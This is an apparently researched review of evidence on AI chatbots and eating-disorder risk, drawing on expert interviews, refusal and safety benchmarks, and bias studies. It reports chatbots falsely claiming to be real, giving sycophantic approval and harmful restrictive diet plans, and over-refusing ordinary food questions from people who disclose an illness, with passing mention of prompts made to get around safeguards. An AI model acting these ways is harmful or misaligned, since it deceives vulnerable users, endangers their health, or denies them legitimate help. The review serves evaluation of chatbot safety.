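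Fortune (2025), citing a study by Common Sense Media, reported that more than 70% of US teenagers had used AI companions and that half used them regularly. Common Sense Media also tested Meta's AI companions and found that they regularly claimed to be real and readily promoted eating disorders, among other dangers. Neither finding shows that the sense of friendship made the content more harmful.

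General research on that point is mixed. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants. Loneliness could cause heavy use as well as result from it. In one of Cheng's experiments, a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how participants judged their own behaviour. But participants read only one reply, so the experiment could not test the effect of a relationship that develops over months.

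Developers can change at least some of this behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests of how well GPT-5 handled users' emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI quickly improved replies to its test prompts, but the scores do not show how much users' reliance changed.

### How a chatbot could reduce exposure

A chatbot generally responds only when someone messages it, while a TikTok feed keeps supplying videos the user didn't ask for, including some that openly promote eating disorders. Someone who uses a chatbot for schoolwork and never mentions food may see no content related to eating disorders. This advantage is smaller for chatbots that send messages first or bring up old subjects, but it is large for anyone who has struggled to get diet videos out of a feed.

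A person talking to a chatbot also has no other patients to compete with, and the chatbot has no body or progress of its own to compare. Clinicians told Winecoff and Klyman that they sometimes avoid group therapy because patients may compete over who is sickest, and online communities can create the same pressure. The designers of the recovery chatbots in *Collective Voice* (2025) instructed them not to give triggering numbers or compare users with other people. The chatbots may break this instruction, but forum moderators cannot rewrite every member's post to follow a similar rule.

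A chatbot can also question a harmful aim. In one Common Sense Media test, a tester posing as a teenager described a symptom of an eating disorder to Meta AI, which replied that it could be a sign of disordered eating and that people could help. A search engine might have returned only pages about digestion. Meta AI dropped the concern as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach. By contrast, in a test about impulsive decisions, Claude kept returning to its concern over several messages and urged the tester to talk to an adult. OpenAI says its models should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

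Cheng's results partly support this more hopeful view. The experiments compared sycophantic replies with critical ones and had no neutral group, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. If so, a single conversation can also move someone in a better direction. People with eating disorders may react differently to a challenge, especially if it feels like an attack on who they are. Winecoff and Klyman mention systems that gently challenge users' beliefs as a promising alternative, and note that rule-based chatbots have used related techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy effectively.

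Finally, a chatbot may replace something worse, such as time on a social media feed. Suppose the person in the earlier example also has 30 exposures a week in a feed, another invented number. With web searches, their weekly total is 34. Switching from search to the chatbot adds eight. If chatting also replaces a third of their feed use, they have 20 exposures in the feed and 12 in the chat, for a total of 32. If it replaces only a tenth, the total is 39. Assuming every exposure has the same effect, the chatbot has to replace a little over a quarter of their feed use to offset the eight exposures it adds.

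How much chatbot use replaces other online activity or conversations with people is unknown, and it probably varies a great deal. Even a mediocre chatbot could be better for someone who would otherwise spend the evening in a forum that promotes eating disorders, but a careful one could still leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have confided in a parent or doctor.

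## What eating-disorder experts said in interviews

Many of the mechanisms above come from Winecoff and Klyman's interviews with eating-disorder specialists. The interviews are a good source of ideas about how harm could happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Who took part and how the study worked

Of the 15 people interviewed, 11 had a doctorate or a medical degree, and most of those treated patients, researched eating disorders or did both. The others were a dietitian, an educator and activist, and two analysts of online networks. Winecoff and Klyman started with people they knew and asked them to suggest others. Winecoff used to research eating disorders, so her contacts included specialists, but colleagues who recommend one another may think alike.

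Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered the expert's work, their knowledge of AI, how their patients used it and which interactions seemed risky. Winecoff then labelled passages in the transcripts. Some labels, such as distorted body image, came from established theory. She added others, including co-rumination with a chatbot, personalised thinspiration and sycophantic approval, when an expert raised something that earlier research had not covered. After discussing the labels with Klyman, she did a second round of labelling and grouped the labels into seven categories of risk. The experts then checked their quotations in a draft and commented on the interpretation, and the authors revised the draft.

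The draft check guards against misquotation, but Winecoff did both rounds of labelling herself, and another researcher might have drawn the categories differently. She and Klyman thought existing assessments focused too much on replies that openly promote eating disorders, so they looked for subtle routes to harm, and it isn't surprising that they found some.

Some of the experts knew little about AI, which is a bigger problem for the claim that chatbots add risk. In those interviews, Winecoff and Klyman explained how AI worked and steered the conversation towards more familiar technologies such as social media. This let them learn from people with valuable clinical knowledge, but an expert who reasons from social media can only say that chatbots may carry the same risks, not that they add new ones. The paper doesn't say how many interviews were conducted this way.

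Winecoff and Klyman did not choose interviewees for their personal experience of an eating disorder. They wanted people who could see patterns across many cases, and they worried that discussing harmful chatbot conversations could distress someone who had been ill. The experts generally agreed that this was a reasonable place to start. Choi's and Gak's teams, however, both found ways to work with people who had lived with these problems. NEDA's *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), a survey by the US charity that ran Tessa, drew almost 2,700 responses from people with eating disorders, their families and professionals.

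### The seven categories of risk

The first category is generalised advice about diet and health. Christine Peat, who directs a US centre for eating disorders, gave the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to lose weight and gets standard public-health guidance, although the chatbot can't detect whether that person already has disordered eating habits. Cheri Levinson, who runs a treatment and research centre, said that people with eating disorders often think in black and white, so they may struggle to question such guidance. Nandini Datta of Stanford's medical school was most concerned about children and adolescents, in whom casual dieting can quickly turn into extreme restriction. A disclaimer may not help much, because people with eating disorders may not interpret it as intended.

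Encouragement of disordered behaviour covers practical help with plainly harmful acts. Datta thought young people who used chatbots this way might become ill faster. In one exchange that Winecoff and Klyman reproduce, a chatbot gave advice on extreme weight loss even though the user had said the aim was unhealthy. Such a reply can share wording with ordinary diet advice, but Winecoff and Klyman keep the two categories apart because they expect the psychological effects to differ.

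A chatbot could also help someone conceal their symptoms. People hide an eating disorder partly out of shame and partly to stop others from interfering, and the longer they succeed, the later treatment starts. Savannah Erwin, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, pointed out that information meant to help parents recognise the illness could also help a teenager escape notice. A chatbot can't verify which of them is asking, but refusing to describe any warning signs would leave worried parents without help.

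Thinspiration is risky because it gives people with eating disorders an ideal to chase, and the experts thought images were especially powerful. Ashley Moskovich of Duke University said that pictures of larger bodies can also push someone to lose weight by showing them what they fear. A filter that detected only very thin bodies would miss those pictures. Text can have a similar effect, such as an idealised account of a celebrity's daily meals that links restrictive eating with beauty and happiness. Datta recalled an influencer with anorexia who refused treatment while presenting her life as happy. Some followers urged her to get help and others praised her weight loss, and she eventually died of the illness.

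The fifth category is reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons. Many people with eating disorders judge their worth by outside standards and treat anything less than perfection as failure. A chatbot could make this worse by rating a user's looks, praising a strict routine, or pointing out small mistakes. These conversations aren't tied to a particular topic, so filters are likely to miss them.

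Experts disagree about what a chatbot should do when such a conversation starts. Richard Lopez, a psychologist, said that if a young person was caught in a stream of negative thoughts about themselves, the tool "should just stop working at that point". The clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* thought just sending isolated people to an official web page might not be enough, and suggested brief pauses and reflective questions. Stopping would end the co-rumination, but someone with nobody else to talk to could take it as a rejection.

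Excessive focus on the body is the category developers would be least likely to think of. People with eating disorders are often unusually sensitive to bodily sensations, and dwelling on them can increase anxiety and worsen symptoms. Matheson once had to warn a team building a digital tool about relaxation exercises that most people would find soothing but that drew attention to particular parts of the body. Another psychologist, who asked to remain anonymous, saw patients become preoccupied with their own image on the screen when therapy moved to video during the pandemic.

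The last category is narrow views of who gets eating disorders. The stereotype is a thin, young, white woman, and people who don't fit it are less likely to recognise their own symptoms or receive a diagnosis. Levinson worried about atypical anorexia in particular, because a chatbot that encourages a heavier person to lose weight may be encouraging the illness. Sharon Maxwell, the educator and activist, said that this kind of advice had left her "undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years" and that she had almost died. When Winecoff and Klyman tried the image generator Stable Diffusion, its images of eating disorders showed thin, conventionally feminine bodies.

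Clinicians are prone to the same stereotype. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who develops chatbots for eating disorders, said that healthcare providers are far less likely to identify the illness in people from underserved groups. Linardon describes a comparison in which ChatGPT-5 recognised eating disorders in written cases more consistently than clinicians did. However, a real user may mention only wanting to lose weight, without the symptoms that a written case sets out.

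Most of these risks existed before chatbots. Forums already help people hide symptoms, and magazines already promote narrow ideals. The labels Winecoff had to add during the analysis are more relevant to whether chatbots add risk, because co-rumination, made-to-order thinspiration and sycophantic approval all depend on a system that responds to the individual.

### How clinicians and chatbots answer a question about food

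Suppose a patient asks why they need to eat as much as their treatment plan says. Erwin said clinicians try not to argue logically with an illness that isn't logical. They might instead say that the patient sounds uncertain, and ask what nourishing themselves means to them. According to Winecoff and Klyman, a chatbot tends to "just answer the question". An accurate explanation would not address the fear behind the question, and could start a debate the patient has rehearsed many times.

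Clinicians can also draw on a patient's history, tone of voice and body language, none of which a chatbot gets from a typed message. Relatives know some of this too. *What are the dangers around AI and body image*, from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, advises them to respond to the emotion behind a harsh remark about the body rather than to its content.

An experiment that wasn't about eating disorders found a similar contrast. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same scripted messages to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. One script was about a relationship problem, and the other began with depression and social anxiety and moved on to suicidal thoughts. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots averaged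 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 for the therapists. They also offered more reassurance and wrote more than three times as many words.

The chatbots were from May 2024, and current ones may ask more questions. The scripts also stayed the same regardless of the replies, so the experiment shows a difference in style but not which style helps people more. A chatbot that answered every practical question by asking about feelings would soon annoy most users.

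Some chatbots look past the literal question. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT and Claude answered invented teenagers. When one teenager described a hurtful comment about their body, ChatGPT said that other people's opinions did not determine their worth, and Claude advised against dieting in response to the comment. Claude's replies also seemed to become more personable during the study, perhaps because of updates. Developers can therefore change a chatbot's tendency to answer only the literal question.

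Fitzsimmons-Craft learned from an early version of a rule-based chatbot that kind responses can still be harmful. The chatbot asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised every answer, even when some users named signs of extreme thinness. Clinicians noticed this when they read the conversations, and the team changed the design. The scripted praise was harmful only in combination with what certain users had typed.

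### Incidental harm and deliberate misuse

Winecoff and Klyman distinguish between incidental harm and deliberate misuse. Harm is incidental when an ordinary conversation interacts with a vulnerability the person already has. Someone might ask an honest question about nutrition, feel anxious about the answer, and then ask about something more restrictive, either in one sitting or over several weeks.

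Some people deliberately misuse chatbots to support their eating disorder. Graphika, where the interviewee Erin McAweeney works, found that some people with eating disorders were building "coach" characters that promote disordered eating. These people already knew what they wanted and could probably have found something similar in a forum, but a chatbot is more private and fits their goals more closely. This mainly makes access easier. Incidental harm has more effect on how often people encounter content related to eating disorders, because it can reach people who were not looking for it.

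A chatbot can refuse an openly harmful request, but to prevent incidental harm it has to detect when a harmless-looking request comes from someone at risk. Like critics of heavy moderation on social media, McAweeney warned that blanket removal also takes away "harm reduction content", which helps people who are still ill stay safer.

Many people probably fall between the two. Someone with anorexia may deliberately seek weight-loss advice without seeing any harm in it, so they would probably think a warning about misuse was meant for someone else.

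### Disagreement over weight-loss advice

The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever helps more than it harms. Winecoff and Klyman mention this only in a footnote, without saying who took which side. The dietitian, Aaron Flores, was sceptical, saying that many people treat ideas centred on weight loss as truths when they are "not effective at all".

Research on obesity treatment offers some support to both sides. According to *A systematic mapping review of individual participant factors related to eating disorder risk* (2026), recent reviews found that the risk of an eating disorder fell or stayed the same for most people after a weight-management programme, although a small group may do badly. Nobody yet knows how to predict who will be in that group. *Unpacking weight management interventions measuring eating disorder risk in adults* (2026) suggests that some programmes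 improve disordered eating because they share components with eating-disorder treatment.

*Components of Adolescent Behavioural Interventions With Eating Disorder Outcomes* (2025) notes that restricting food predicts later eating disorders in observational studies that follow people over time. Some of those people may have been restricting because an illness had already begun, so the link may overstate the harm of dieting.

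Much depends on whether a chatbot's advice is more like a supervised programme or dieting alone. At present it seems closer to dieting alone, since the chatbot usually advises anyone who asks and no professional watches for signs of trouble. Eating disorders are common even among people for whom the advice might seem most suitable. The mapping review cites an estimate that 14% of adults seeking treatment for obesity have binge-eating disorder.

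### How well other evidence supports the experts

Winecoff and Klyman wanted to establish which risks matter clinically before considering what existing tests could measure, because they thought developers too often measure whatever is easiest. They did not systematically test any chatbots, but they collected some examples from public systems between December 2024 and December 2025, leaving out the most extreme on the experts' advice. These examples show that chatbots can give risky replies, but not how often they do, because the examples were hand-picked.

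Clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* raised similar concerns. They said that adolescents and young adults sometimes used chatbots as an alternative source of guidance, and worried that people whose illness felt like part of them would avoid treatment and look for a system that didn't challenge them. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot replies and found some that reinforced disordered behaviour, gave overgeneralised health advice or missed emotional cues. This is stronger support than more opinions would be, because it shows several of the predicted problems in real replies.

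Some of the later work is not independent of the interviews. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who was interviewed, is also an author of the study in which Wang and colleagues scored chatbots' replies using the seven categories. *From Skepticism to Support* (Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft, 2025) favours specialised systems built by experts over general-purpose ones. Several other interviewees have also developed digital tools for patients. Their experience makes their warnings better informed, but it also gives them a professional interest in specialised systems.

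Popular accounts can make the findings sound more certain than they are. *AI and Teen Diet Risks* (Gallagher, 2025), an article for parents, lists six risks instead of seven and says that AI systems "tend to wrongly report" that only thin girls have eating disorders. The experts warned that chatbots might spread this stereotype, but Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how often they do.

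## Tests of single answers

Single-turn tests let researchers change one detail of a message, such as a mention of anorexia, and see how the answer changes. Most of the recent safety tests used open models, which anyone can download and run. A downloaded model stays the same throughout a study, while a company can update a product such as ChatGPT at any time. But far more people use the leading products, which can have extra instructions and filters that a downloaded model lacks.

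In one of the earliest tests, in 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried eating-disorder prompts on several chatbots and image generators. They often produced harmful material, partly in response to prompts written to get around safeguards. That winter, *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested ChatGPT 3.5 and an early version of Claude with scripts for invented teenagers. Both chatbots sent the teenagers to trusted adults but not to official sources such as the NHS, and their tips on healthy eating sometimes turned into tips on eating less. Developers have replaced those models several times since.

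### Refusals after a disclosure

Giulia Pucci and colleagues sent 11,712 prompts to three small open models from 2024 (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) for *Food Noise & False Safety*. Each prompt combined a context with a request. A neutral context was a general aim, such as "I want to eat well". A risky context usually stated that the writer had a particular eating disorder, and sometimes gave a misleading account of who was asking.

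In neutral requests, the writer asked for a meal suggestion or a one-day meal plan, or asked whether they could eat a certain food. In risky requests, the writer asked for a severely restrictive meal plan, or asked whether they could eat something that isn't food. "Neutral" was a loose label, since the neutral contexts included "I want to lose weight".

The table gives the share of replies that refused completely, which includes replies that only directed the person to a doctor or support organisation.

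| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Gemma's refusals depended much more on the context than on the request. It refused 94% of ordinary questions in a risky context, such as whether someone with anorexia could eat butter, but only 2% of risky requests in a neutral context.

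Only 24 of the 264 prompts behind that 2% asked for a restrictive meal plan. The other 240 weren't about food, and a plain "no" could count as an answer instead of a refusal. The paper's word counts show more clearly how the models handled the 24 meal-plan requests. Foods typical of a diet plan appeared in 23 of Gemma's replies and in all 24 from each of the other models, so the models evidently wrote the plans almost every time. When the same request came in a risky context, only about a fifth of replies from Gemma and Llama named such foods, but Qwen's still did nearly every time.

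Gemma and Llama therefore protected people who disclosed an illness much more than people who didn't. Someone who didn't see their restriction as an illness would probably have received the plan. Someone in recovery who mentioned anorexia and asked what to eat today would often have received only a referral, perhaps when they were trying to eat.

Refusing to answer a question like the one about butter can be the right response. Clinicians who commented on the replies said that asking permission to eat a food can be part of the illness, and that even a balanced answer may make the person more dependent on reassurance. But a model that refuses to write a meal plan for someone with anorexia should at least be as careful about writing a severely restrictive plan for a stranger.

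Qwen's refusal rates are doubtful. Software sorted the replies by looking for certain phrases, and its labels matched human ones 99.6% of the time, but Pucci and colleagues checked it on the same 268 replies they had used to develop it. People found no refusals among the 45 of those replies that Qwen gave in risky contexts, while the software found refusal rates of 46% and 70% in the full set. Either the sample was unusual or the software mislabeled many answers as refusals. Gemma's results were more consistent.

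Llama's refusal rate also varied by disorder, from 82% for prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa to 41% for those that mentioned binge-eating disorder. Pucci and colleagues suggest that models give better protection for disorders that appear more often in their training text. A lower refusal rate isn't necessarily worse, since a person who binge eats may get more from a sensible answer about regular meals than from a referral. Llama also refused men most often (67%), followed by women (57%) and nonbinary people (47%). The other two models varied by only a few points.

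Across all prompts and models, the software classified 64% of replies as complete refusals. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because 93% of the prompts had a risky context.

### A clinician's view of the replies

An eating-disorder clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. The 44.7% safe rate that Pucci and colleagues report covers only the 208 replies that gave advice, 93 of which were rated safe. The clinician also rated all 60 complete refusals as safe, which brings the total to 153 of 268 replies, or 57%.

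When the context was neutral, 54 of 69 replies to neutral requests were safe, but only 18 of 63 replies to risky requests were, the worst result of the four conditions. Each of the three models gave six safe replies out of 21 to the risky requests.

In risky contexts, all 45 of Gemma's replies were safe, compared with nine of Qwen's 45. The paper's introduction says that unsafe replies rose to 68.2% in risky contexts, but that figure covers only Qwen's replies to risky requests. In the same contexts, 91% of its replies to ordinary requests were unsafe, because it kept giving food advice to people who had just mentioned an eating disorder.

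Refusals and safe replies did not fully overlap. Seven of Gemma's safe replies to risky requests in risky contexts were not refusals, perhaps because they told the person not to do it. Other replies opened with advice to see a specialist but then supplied a meal plan. The software detected this pattern in 0.2% of all replies, but clinicians considered it especially worrying because the reply sounds careful while giving the person something to act on.

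The clinician applied a strict standard, rating a reply unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive, compulsive or reassurance-seeking eating, even with a disclaimer. Of the 69 replies to ordinary questions in neutral contexts, 15 failed. Such replies were criticized for dividing foods into healthy and less healthy ones and for mentioning moderation and portions, which most readers would find harmless.

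Another specialist might have separated safe answers from unsafe ones differently, and the study had no second set of safety ratings for comparison. It also rated every refusal as safe, which leaves out the harm of turning someone away.

### Counting "food noise"

Pucci and colleagues also looked for language that might feed food noise, an intrusive and distressing preoccupation with food. They couldn't observe anyone's thoughts, so they counted words associated with dieting, such as popular diet foods, cooking methods and terms for restriction. When both the context and the request were neutral, between 83% and 88% of replies named at least one listed food, and between 74% and 86% contained a restriction term. They conclude that even people who ask neutral questions are likely to encounter diet-culture language.

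But the lists match a lot of ordinary writing about food, because they include words such as "small", "fresh", "sliced" and "grilled". In more than 40% of the neutral prompts, the writer asked whether they could eat broccoli, quinoa, salmon, avocado or peanut butter. All five are on the list of foods, so a reply could match just by repeating the question.

The counts are more useful for comparing conditions. When both context and request were risky, restriction words appeared in 5% of Llama's replies, 23% of Gemma's and 41% of Qwen's, all well below the neutral figures. The paper's tables mostly contradict Linardon's review, which says food noise was most pronounced in high-risk scenarios.

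Much of the fall came from refusals, which contain few words about food. Llama refused more often when the risk was higher, but when it did answer, listed words made up 9.4% of the text in the neutral condition and 9.8% in the riskiest one, which is not a significant change. In Gemma's answers, however, the share fell from 9.1% to 1.3%.

### Questions from a real forum

Invented prompts allow clean comparisons but rarely resemble what people write. Wang and colleagues instead used 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. Many used the community's own vocabulary, an implicit sign that the writer might be vulnerable. The three models they tested, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and the very large GLM 5.2, were much newer than Pucci's.

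Each model gave 17 answers of no more than 150 words to every question, one without a user profile and one with each of 16 short profiles. The profiles imitated those that members of such communities write on social media. They included a hobby or favourite game and two of three characteristics: race, gender and body size. About 70% also disclosed an eating disorder.

Claude acted as the LLM judge. It rated each reply as low, medium or high risk in each of the seven categories that Winecoff and Klyman developed from their expert interviews. A low-risk rating earned two points, a medium-risk rating one and a high-risk rating none. The safety score is the total divided by the maximum possible:

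safety score = (points in category 1 + … + points in category 7) ÷ (7 × 2)

A reply with five low ratings, one medium and one high earns 5 × 2 + 1 + 0 = 11 points out of 14, or 79%. On questions with a profile, Gemma averaged 79.5%, GLM 82.8% and Qwen 67.7%.

Good ratings can make up for a dangerous one in the total score. A reply that gave practical help with a harmful behaviour, but got top ratings in the other six categories, would earn 12 points and score 86%. A reply that was slightly bland in two categories and otherwise fine would get the same score. An average in the eighties can therefore include some very harmful replies, so the number of high-risk ratings is a better guide to serious harm.

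High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models received the question without a profile, and average scores were six to eight points lower. This suggests that the models often missed signs of illness in the wording of the question. They did worst at giving general diet advice and at avoiding encouragement of disordered behaviour, and best at refusing to help people conceal their symptoms.

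Replies to profiles with an explicit disclosure scored 10 to 14 points higher. The comparison seems to be with the question alone, so other details in the profile could explain some of the difference, but probably not much. Most profiles contained a disclosure, and profiles overall raised scores by only six to eight points, so those without a disclosure can't have helped much and may have made the replies slightly worse. One step on the rating scale is about seven points, so a gain of 14 points is like moving one category from high risk to low.

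Disclosure worsened results in one category, narrow views of who gets eating disorders. Wang and colleagues think the models became more cautious without challenging stereotypes in the question. The criteria may account for part of the drop, because a low-risk rating requires an explicit statement that eating disorders affect all kinds of people. A kind and cautious reply that never mentioned who gets them would lose points.

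Only 0.04% of the replies in Wang and colleagues' study were refusals, compared with 64% in Pucci's. The newer models may well be more willing to engage, but the two studies also defined refusals differently. Wang and colleagues counted only flat refusals with no real engagement. A reply that declined to give a diet plan and gently suggested seeing a doctor would count as a refusal in Pucci's study but as a low-risk answer in Wang's.

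### Body size, gender and race

Wang and colleagues sent every question with each of the 16 profiles, so they could compare replies to users who differed in one respect. Body size made the biggest difference. Replies to people with a low weight scored higher than replies to people with a high weight, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 points for Qwen. Fifteen points is about two steps on the rating scale, and 25 points is three or four.

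Some of that gap is reasonable, because a model should be very careful with the person in the low-weight profiles, who was already dangerously thin and wanted to lose more weight. That is strong evidence of illness and immediate physical danger. But the heavier person also wanted to lose weight and asked the same question in the same language, often with the same disclosure. This situation worried Levinson because the heavier person may have atypical anorexia.

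The true gap could be larger. The judge, Claude, read the profile too, and its criteria were stricter when the user showed signs of vulnerability. If Claude also associated eating disorders with thinness, it would have graded the replies to thin users more harshly, which would have narrowed the measured gap.

Women received safer replies than men, and White users received safer replies than Black or Asian users, with no significant difference between Black and Asian users. These gaps were too consistent to be due to chance, but they were generally below five points, which is less than one step on the scale. The choice of model mattered more for any one person, since Qwen scored about 12 points below Gemma.

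### How reliable the LLM judge was

One clinician graded 90 of the replies using the same criteria as Claude. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time. Their agreement was 0.77 on a measure that gives larger disagreements more weight, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Compared with the clinician, Claude understated the risk in 18% of ratings and overstated it in 7%. If every disagreement was by a single step, the clinician's scores would average five or six points lower than Claude's.

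As a judge, Claude was least reliable on stereotypes about eating disorders and on concealment. It understated the risk in a quarter of its concealment ratings, more often than in any other category. The models also appeared to do best on concealment, so Claude's leniency may explain part of that result.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to Claude, because Claude saw the original question and the clinician saw only the reply. The two could therefore disagree without either making a mistake. Another clinician might also have agreed with Claude more often.

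All 90 replies were to questions without a profile, so nobody checked the judge on the replies behind the gaps in body size, gender and race, or behind the gain from disclosure. Equal leniency toward everyone would leave those differences intact, but more leniency toward some groups would distort them. A few clinicians could largely settle whether this happened by grading replies to matched profiles without knowing which profile each reply was for.

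### Recognising an illness in a written case

Other studies test whether a model can identify what is wrong with a patient from a written description. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, Linardon and Messer (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 two such cases, 20 times each. One described a person with a restrictive eating disorder whose weight was low, average or higher. ChatGPT recognised a definite or possible eating disorder in every reply when the weight was low or average, and in 90% of replies when it was higher. The rates for clinicians who had read the case for earlier research were 47%, 21% and 16%, respectively. ChatGPT also always recommended specialist treatment. Gemini and Claude gave similar results.

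This result is impressive. It seems to conflict with the large weight gap that Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and different tasks. Here, ChatGPT received a full list of symptoms and a direct question about the problem. A model may correctly identify anorexia in a heavier person when given that information, yet miss the possibility when someone asks for a diet. With only two cases, the study is also better evidence of how consistently ChatGPT handled those descriptions than of how it would handle others.

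Other work has found similar results for clear cases. Witkowska and Bzikowska-Jura (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anorexia Nervosa Care*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini a description of a patient with anorexia, and both got the diagnosis right.

Ambiguous symptoms leave more room for bias in diagnosis. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 cases in which the symptoms stayed the same while the patient's race, gender, income and other characteristics changed. They asked ten models for a single diagnosis. The models correctly diagnosed nearly every clear case of anorexia. When the symptoms were ambiguous, they diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latino patients. They diagnosed most of the Black and Latino patients with depression instead.

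The models also diagnosed anorexia in 30% of men and 18% of women, the reverse of the usual stereotype. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) compared otherwise similar cases of anorexia and bulimia. According to Linardon's review, the model's estimates of the patients' impairment varied with gender. Together with Llama's tendency to refuse men more often, these results suggest that the direction of gender bias varies across models and tasks. A developer would have to test for it in each new system.

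It isn't clear which patients the models in McCalla's study misdiagnosed. In the paper's printed example, the ambiguous patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, so depression may be the better diagnosis. The study shows that changing only a patient's race can change the diagnosis, which is worrying, but a higher rate of anorexia diagnoses isn't necessarily more accurate. Most of the models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

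Stereotypes also appear in images. Linardon describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 produced images of people with anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder, and all of them showed young White women. The images became much more varied when the prompt asked the model to avoid clichés.

### Leading chatbots and longer use

A few studies have tested advice from the best-known chatbots. Yim and colleagues took 3,634 posts from eating-disorder communities on Reddit and had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral reply as a peer supporter would. The AI replies were generally longer and more polite than the 22,359 replies from people, but also more repetitive. Clinicians then reviewed 100 of the AI replies and found harmful ones from every model, including some that favoured weight loss. They didn't review the human replies, so the study doesn't show whether the forum's answers would have been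 safer.

In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) posed as four invented 15-year-olds with overweight or obesity and asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity for three-day weight-loss plans. Every chatbot produced a plan for every teenager, giving 60 days of meals. On average, the plans provided much less energy than a specialist dietitian's plan for the same teenager, and a different balance of nutrients.

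The dietitian had already reduced calories for the two teenagers with obesity, so the shortfall isn't just the normal result of planning for weight loss. The shortfall is based on one dietitian's judgement and a single day's reference menu for each teenager. None of the invented teenagers mentioned an eating disorder, and a clinic might well advise some of them to change how they eat, but it would also check on them afterwards.

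Other tests were more encouraging. In *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* (2026), mental health professionals rated ChatGPT-4o's replies to 32 concerns about symptoms of bulimia. Linardon reports that they gave the replies full marks for information and 4.3 out of 5 for emotional support, but only 1.9 for practical help such as access to services. He also describes a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek answered 20 questions that parents of teenagers with anorexia often ask, with 88% to 92% accuracy. Chatbots seem to do best when, as in these tests, users say openly what they are dealing with and want help with it.

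Open models' scores don't transfer directly to these products. Pucci and colleagues gave their models no standing instructions, and Wang and colleagues gave theirs general instructions to be helpful and precise. A company could make its product safer than the bare model by adding instructions about eating disorders, filtering replies or treating teenagers differently. It could also make the product riskier by adding a memory feature that repeatedly brings up a weight goal. GLM is about 25 times the size of Gemma but scored only about three points higher, so it isn't safe to assume that the leading models do better because they are bigger.

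Single answers are also a poor guide to what happens to someone who uses a chatbot every day. Suppose one answer in 100, at random, is unsafe. A person who reads 120 answers a week, like the one in the earlier example, would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer each week. In practice, unsafe answers probably cluster around certain people and subjects, so many users would see none and a few would see many.

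Answers may also change as a conversation goes on. Wang and colleagues tried using simulated users to extend their conversations, but the simulated users steered away from the original question, which made it hard to tell what effect the profile had. They therefore limited the test to single replies, and they warn that their scores may make the models look safer than they are in longer use.

These studies show that chatbots can give vulnerable people harmful answers, and that many of the models did so more readily when the person hadn't disclosed an illness. None of the studies put the same questions to a search engine, so whether that person would have found the same material just as easily with a web search is still untested.

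## Tests of longer conversations and simulated users

Someone might ask a chatbot for a healthier breakfast, then a meal plan for the week, then help sticking to it after a bad day. A dietitian might approve of each answer separately, but together the answers could give a person with anorexia a new set of rigid food rules.

The signs of illness can also be spread across a conversation. In one evening, a user might mention guilt after lunch and later dread of a friend's birthday dinner. A clinician who read both messages might start to worry, and a chatbot has to make the same connection. Once a chatbot has praised a plan, it may be more likely to keep praising it.

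The problems that multi-turn tests can find depend on who plays the user and how much of the conversation the grader reads. A person or a language model can react to each reply, as a real user would. A script can't react, but it sends every chatbot the same messages. A grader who reads the whole conversation can notice harm that builds up, while one who sees only single replies will probably miss it.

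### A test written and graded by clinicians

In May 2026, the Seattle company mpathic launched mPACT-ED, an eating-disorder test for chatbots in which clinicians wrote the conversations and graded the replies. Wang and colleagues describe its three levels of risk as symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, openly disordered eating, and high vulnerability. According to the company's press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), the conversations included obvious and subtle signs of danger. The clinicians marked helpful and harmful behaviour in the replies, and assessed whether each model detected the risk, interpreted it correctly and responded well. More dangerous scenarios counted more towards the final score.

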